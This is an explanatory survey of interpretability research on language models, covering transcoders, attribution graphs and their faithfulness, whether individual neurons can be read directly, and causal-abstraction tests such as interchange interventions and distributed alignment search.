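Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k. Language models often amplify the same concept over many layers, and a cross-layer feature can replace the whole series. On one prompt about capital cities, this shortened the average path from input to output to 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary per-layer transcoders.

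The largest of these transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235 active. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLPs at once, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

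A substitute that gives a different answer half the time cannot explain a particular output. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the output of every MLP.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.
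3. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, which is the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. This term also stays constant.

The only remaining nonlinear steps are the activation functions of the features. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is then

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects arriving at a feature add up exactly to its input.

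An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. By default, it removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main routes. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts at the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features on either route in the original model greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the features of the other route, as one would expect if the routes are parallel.

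### Exact on one prompt

The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on the prompt it was built for, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder. If the transcoder always returned zero, each error term would equal the whole MLP output and the match would still be exact. The match can fail on other inputs because the error terms stay fixed. Suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder computes 2x. At x = 3, the true output is 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 3. At x = 4, the substitute gives 8 + 3 = 11, but the true output is 16.

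Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. The model can respond to large changes by switching features on and off, which a first-order expansion cannot do, but it may not switch them as the original network would.

One check is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms, which nobody can interpret. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. Even at 0.61, about two-fifths of the influence starts at error terms.

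Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute its outputs differently from the MLP, and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore tested the attribution graphs by changing activations.

### Perturbing the original model

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph from the original model, one at a time, and measured how the later features changed. The measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable fidelity in a similar test of an image generator, FLUX.1.

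Some of this agreement between graph and experiment is almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is calculated by multiplying known vectors. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, the informative test is to suppress A and check whether C changes too.

A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions, perhaps because the replacement model cannot adjust its frozen normalisation. Larger transcoders, which reconstructed activations better, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test. The test held attention patterns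 fixed in the original model, so it could not detect errors that arise when a perturbation changes those patterns.

Individual case studies look better than these averages. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually changed several features at once, often had to push them well below zero to affect the output, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

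In a companion study, they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph passed through features for Texas, and replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this as a partly independent check. The features belong to the transcoder, but the original model produced "Sacramento", and a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not occur. The experiment is evidence for an intermediate step involving the state, though it does not establish that the original model has a unit corresponding to each feature.

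### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information attention heads moved, but not why they moved it. After a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph links the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer B to a feature for text that follows "(B)", without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made a graph "essentially useless".

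A graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and the researchers found them only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Error terms can hide even more. In a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

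The features may also be narrower than the concepts people want to explain. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

In 2025, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, published replications of many of the original findings on smaller open models and described two further problems. First, an attribution graph records one calculation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Second, transcoders can break up geometric structure. There is evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the graphs contain separate "lookup table" features for different combinations of digits. These features can reproduce the result on each prompt without revealing the general rule.

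### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the true mechanism is known and a transcoder learns a different one. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It does this with two neurons for each number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. At p, the correct solution needs three active features, one for each 1. The sparsity penalty makes it cheaper to use a single feature that recognises p and outputs p:

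p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The transcoder learned such a feature even when p made up only 5% of the data, and it rotated the ordinary features so that they were inactive at p. The original network doesn't treat p differently from other inputs, so the transcoder produces the right output through the wrong mechanism. Such features became more common with more repetition and a heavier sparsity penalty.

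With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the memorised feature correctly returns 1, 1, 1 for the first three places of p. If the first number falls to 0.9, the true outputs are 0.9, 1, 1, but this feature lowers all three to 0.9. The Jacobians at p reveal the difference without any change to the input. For the first three places they are

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
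| Each output of the true network | 1 on y₁ only | 1 on y₂ only | 1 on y₃ only |
| Each output of the memorised feature | 1 on all three | 1 on all three | 1 on all three |

Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, so the method multiplies both by random vectors v and penalises the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖². This penalty removed the memorised feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

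The remedy has weaknesses. A transcoder can adjust its derivatives, with little loss of sparsity, by creating barely active features with large weights. An exact Jacobian match may also be undesirable in a real network. If a concept uses ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian will contain small effects of those other concepts, which the transcoder should leave out. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), features that copy the network's own neurons account for nearly all of the transcoders' Jacobian match in later layers of Google's Gemma models.

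Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the two networks described earlier that compute the minimum of two numbers, because the mechanisms have the same derivatives wherever these exist. Matching derivatives corrects a substitute that computes the wrong function near its training data. Olah presents the work as a preliminary note and does not test the method on a language model.

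### Two steps rewritten as one

Per-layer transcoders must predict each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, which limits how far they can depart from the original model. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because an early feature can write directly to the output of a later MLP. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible consequence when they asked a model for the country that corresponds to Copenhagen. Graphs from per-layer transcoders contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not show this interaction.

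*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines the problem in a network with known weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The first layer finds the differences within each pair:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

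The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and produced the final answer directly from the inputs.

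The training loss encourages this. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds relatively little penalty, because the usual penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. Writing with equal strength to N layers multiplies that length by √N, whereas using N separate features would multiply the total by N. For two layers, the factors are 1.41 and 2. The gap is wider for strong features in Ameisen and colleagues' version, where the penalty levels off.

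Discussing the result, one reader suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. A hand-written shortcut supports both arguments. It sums four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs, and skips the intermediate step.

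| Input (a, b, c, d) | Two-step network | One-step shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0.9, −0.9) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e, f, g and h held at 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two agree whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, so testing fractions in that range would not expose the shortcut. An input of 2 or an intervention on the intermediate neurons can expose it.

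Evidence that this happens in language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, but per-layer graphs spread it evenly across layers.

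The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same output. Gemma completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the original model produce "selling" instead. The same features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. This is good evidence that the general features affect the model's output. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account of this example could be right.

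They propose penalising the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that skipping steps no longer reduces the penalty. Another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 and found little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Restricting each feature to a few nearby layers would prevent the longest shortcuts but also split up concepts that persist through the network. To distinguish a persistent concept from a chain of steps, one can block the connection between layers in the original model. A concept that several layers merely amplify should survive, whereas a step that depends on an earlier one should fail.

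### Comparing features with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested feature recovery in a language model with a known set of units. The researchers trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to contribute at a time. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, called value vectors. Most of the neurons were easy to label, so they could serve as a reference for what a transcoder or sparse autoencoder should find.

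Korznikov and colleagues trained one of each on the middle layer, with the correct number of features and limit of eight active features. For every true value vector, they found the most similar decoder vector, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| Measure | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to true value vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalised output error | 0.01 | 0.038 |

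The sparse autoencoder had an easier task in one respect, because it receives the output it has to reconstruct. The transcoder receives only the MLP's input and must also learn when each feature should be active. Korznikov and colleagues think this extra constraint rules out features that are convenient for reconstructing outputs but do not correspond to neurons. The transcoder still performed better when they changed the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity, so its advantage did not depend on having exactly the same form as the MLP.

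The result favours training a substitute on a layer's function over training it on the layer's outputs alone, but even a close fit guarantees little. With an output error of only 1%, the average similarity was still 0.709, and a vector with that similarity has only half of its squared length along the true direction. The encoder vectors, which determine when features become active, were further off, at 0.564. These conditions are favourable, since researchers studying an ordinary model do not know how many features to look for or whether the model has a sparse set of true units at all.

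Training on the function of the whole network may not help further. In the joint replication study, Lindsey and colleagues report fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the complete replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

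## Whether the network's own neurons can be read directly

A transcoder only imitates an MLP, so attribution graphs need error terms to make up the difference. Researchers who study the MLP's own neurons avoid this problem. Apart from a constant, an MLP's output for one token is exactly

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Nobody has to train a second model, and switching off a neuron changes the network itself. But the sum explains little unless people can say what each neuron does, and for several years much of the field thought that they usually could not.

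### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who labelled it "cat" would wrongly predict its activation on a photograph of a car and the effect of removing it.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts share neurons but each has its own pattern of activations over them. Suppose three concepts, A, B and C, share two neurons whose activations can be negative. A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's pattern and applying ReLU.

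| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Detected A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The later layer detects each concept perfectly when it occurs alone, but two at once interfere, so the arrangement suits concepts that rarely occur together. No single label fits neuron 1, which responds to all three. To understand the network, a researcher would first have to recover the three patterns, and sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attempts to do this. According to a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, superposition had seemed the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues consider the evidence for superposition ample.

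Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Two neurons could represent two concepts as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so that both neurons respond to both concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A neuron may also seem polysemantic only because researchers have overlooked what the things that activate it have in common.

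### A second look at InceptionV1

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find them. In one circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" in a pattern for later layers to detect. Cammarata now says no later neuron detects that pattern, so the circuit lacks the step that would make it superposition. According to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026), Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars simply detects a V shape common to both.

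Cammarata also retrained the classifier with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. Neurons were also broadly interpretable in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that a network with too few neurons has to mix concepts arbitrarily.

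As with ExpO, the improved explanations describe a different network. They show that the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers was avoidable, but they do not make those layers readable. Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. These neurons had come to detect related features as well, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such a neuron looks polysemantic to someone who sees only the fully trained network.

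### What counts as one job

Most current language models have gated neurons, whose activation is

a = σ(g) · u

Here g and u are dot products of the MLP's input with two different weight vectors, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since u can have either sign, the neuron can either add its output vector w to the residual stream or subtract it. Researchers therefore label strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and Cammarata calls them the neuron's two poles.

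In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used weaker tools and studied a different model.

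The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related, but predicting every activation would require a longer label. Cammarata offers the percentage only as a rough guide, and says that reviewers felt unanchored by an early version of the essay without one.

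Other work confirms that strong activations are easier to label. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one could tell apart the texts that activate different units. When they used only the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features, but when they sampled from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that splits single neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into several meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions. A neuron's label may therefore be valid only for its strongest activations.

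In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's predictions depend on its weakly active neurons. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%.

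Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could predict strong activations. A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles those passages. In a harder, interventional test, they removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the restorable damage. A description that merely sounded right would not repair the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

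### One output for unrelated inputs

Two unrelated inputs can require the same output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention "John", the output that the two contexts share.

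Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, therefore label neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

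The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding of polysemanticity, because a neuron may promote one concept on one prompt and a different concept on another without ever promoting both together. Shone and Dunlap also read the output vectors with the J-lens, which averages derivatives over many prompts, so the translation into words is approximate even though the vectors are exact.

### Transcoders often rediscover neurons

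If neurons were the wrong units, one would expect transcoders to learn something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. They count a feature as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, so they first had to combine these into one. For strong activations σ(g) is close to g, and

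g · u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The activation is therefore strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large, so each sign has its own input direction.

In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such copies account for 57.9% of feature activity at one billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion. They make up only 5.9% and 37.1% of the features, but they are active much more often than the others. Their share of features rises because the larger models have more neurons to copy, while the transcoders had the same number of features throughout.

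The copies account for nearly all of the transcoders' Jacobian match with the MLP, but the match is weak. In one layer of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 means they are proportional. The features that are not copies reached only 0.05 by themselves. The copies therefore do not reproduce most of the layer's local behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test faithfulness under larger interventions.

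They also trained pairs of transcoders on this layer from different random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Of these, copies of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Enlarging the transcoder from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 recurring features. The largest transcoder had about as many recurring features as the layer has neurons (20,480, counting each sign separately), but more than half of those features did not match any neuron. Many of the features that failed to recur had stayed close to their random starting weights, with at least one training method. They may therefore have failed to recur because they were poorly trained, even if the network does use combinations of neurons.

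Transcoders are still better at some things. They reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately, and they may be more useful in early layers, where few features copy neurons. They also capture specific word pairs. For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best detector and checked the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the right pair 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons.

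Keeping only an MLP's strongest neurons can sometimes preserve the model's predictions better than replacing the MLP with a transcoder, but only if a trained linear map corrects the neurons' combined output. Without that map, the neurons do worse than transcoders on both predictions and reconstruction. Keeping only the strongest neurons is therefore also an approximation, even though the neurons come from the original network.

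### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small set of neurons can account for a whole behaviour. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, which partly explains why they favoured sparse autoencoders. Each entry sums contributions from the whole layer. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

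Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on sentences they had not used to find the circuit. The model's preference for the right verb remained when they set all other MLP neurons to their average activations, but almost disappeared when they did this to the 200 neurons instead. They ran these tests on the original model, so errors in a substitute model could not affect the results.

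The paper also repeats the transcoder work's Dallas experiment, using the chat version of the same model. From 257 neurons with high attribution scores, the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any other group also altered the answer, except the group for the general concept of a state. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 such questions tested.

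The 23 neurons give a readable explanation, but they are fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the automatically selected circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret, since recovering just over 80% of the behaviour on the agreement task took about 100,000 of them.

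### The distance from labels to an explanation

Larger models need more active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep active on each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read that many for every token.

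The same study raises doubts about how typical Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% for the other experts alone. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, so the router's sorting produced much of their apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the Goodfire model.

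Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promises too much. According to the news report on it, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can recognise what nearly every neuron does without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

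Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. A practical comparison suggests they matter for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using individual neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

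Arithmetic is a clearer case. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, which fall into groups with different periodic responses to the numbers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The neurons' causal importance is clear, but labeling each one would not explain how their periodic responses combine to give the right sum.

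## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values

An explanation of how a network adds has to include the steps of a procedure, the part of the network that carries out each step, and a prediction of what happens when one of them is changed. Causal abstraction is the theory behind tests of these predictions. It starts from a causal model and an alignment. The causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones, and the alignment pairs each variable with a part of the network. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

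### Interchange interventions

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get an intermediate sum S, stores S in a hidden neuron L, and then adds the third. An interchange intervention tests this by using activation patching and comparing the result with the output the hypothesis predicts. For the base input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying L's activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14.

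For example, if L held only the first number, the same patch would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. L would still affect the output, but the hypothesis would be wrong.

In general, let N be the network, A the algorithm, X a variable of A and π the part of the network aligned with X. Let τ be the map that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. For a base input b and a source input s, the requirement is

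τ(N with π set to its value on s, run on b) = A with X set to its value on τ(s), run on τ(b)

The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the result, while the right side translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. An exact abstraction satisfies this equation for every permitted intervention. In practice, researchers test a sample of input pairs and usually compare only the final outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass:

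IIA = (pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (pairs tested)

A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may reach the answers by other steps.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable can be spread across several neurons. Suppose the adding network's hidden layer has two neurons that hold (S + w)/√2 and (S − w)/√2, where w is the third number. Swapping either neuron's value changes both S and w. But the sum of the two activations divided by √2 is S, and their difference divided by √2 is w, so rotating the activations by 45 degrees separates the variables.

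Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. It multiplies the base and source activations by an orthogonal matrix R, copies the first k entries from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network continue. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. With k = 1, the patched activation is

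h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and v is a direction of length 1. The patch gives the base activation the source's component along v and leaves the rest alone. Since DAS chooses v to produce the predicted outputs, researchers have to measure IIA on pairs they did not use in the search.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making changes that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is true. In the adding network, S is 4 for both (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 9), so if L holds S, L's value on the second input can replace its value on the first. The neuron for the third number can take its value from (7, 0, 5), where the third number is also 5, and any neuron that supposedly does nothing can take its value from a random input. After all these replacements, the output for (1, 3, 5) should still be 9.

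Researchers make the replacements on many inputs and compare the network's average loss before and after:

loss recovered = (E_random − E_scrubbed) / (E_random − E_model)

E_model is the ordinary loss, E_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and E_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0, the hypothesis recovers 80% of the loss.

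A vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps, and one that treats the whole network as a single step permits almost none. The average loss can also hide errors that cancel out. If two concepts share a neuron and sometimes interfere, scrubbing moves the resulting mistakes to other inputs. The average loss stays about the same, even though the hypothesis doesn't account for which inputs the network gets wrong.

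### Finding the inputs on which an alignment holds

An IIA of 78% may mean that swaps fail more or less at random, or that the alignment works on some inputs and fails on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by testing every pair in a sample of inputs that the network answers correctly. They connect two inputs if swapping works in both directions, then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

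They first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned on a logic task. The model receives six tokens and has to evaluate (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where

- o₁ means that the third and fifth tokens differ,
- o₂ means that the first and sixth differ, and
- o₃ means that the second and fourth are the same.

The model reached 99.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues began with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis with only one variable, the final answer. DAS aligned this variable almost perfectly with the last token position, as expected, but also found an earlier position in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.

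The larger bucket at this position contained mostly inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false. On these inputs the final answer equals o₃, so a position that stores only o₃ would look as if it stored the answer. The next table shows the effect of swapping only o₃.

| "o₁ and o₂" in the base | "o₁ and o₂" in the source | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | o₃ of the source | o₃ of the source |
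| True | True | True | True |
| False | True | True | o₃ of the source |
| True | False | o₃ of the source | True |

The predictions can fail only in the last two rows, and only when o₃ is false in the source. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each is true half the time, this happens for 3 in 16 random pairs. The IIA would then be about 81%, close to the measured value, so an incomplete hypothesis explains nearly all the failures.

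Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a variable, and DAS found an almost perfect match for it at another position in layer 7. An earlier position, in layer 5, matched it only partly. Bucketing the inputs again there separated those with o₁ false from the rest, revealing o₁ as a further component. In the completed hypothesis, the model computes "o₁ and o₂" first and then combines the result with o₃. Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not use the equivalent formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

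Starting from an explanation with a mediocre score, the method identified the inputs on which that explanation held and led to a better one. This was an easy case, however, because the researchers knew the formula and could recognise what separated the buckets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify the task and a candidate alignment, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with one variable.

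The researchers also applied the method to models they had not trained. Gemma 2 2B was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable, but the hypothesis worked well when the statement was among the first three or was the last. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position by hand. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based on position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features. Testing on new inputs matters because one can always find some group of inputs that happened to pass.

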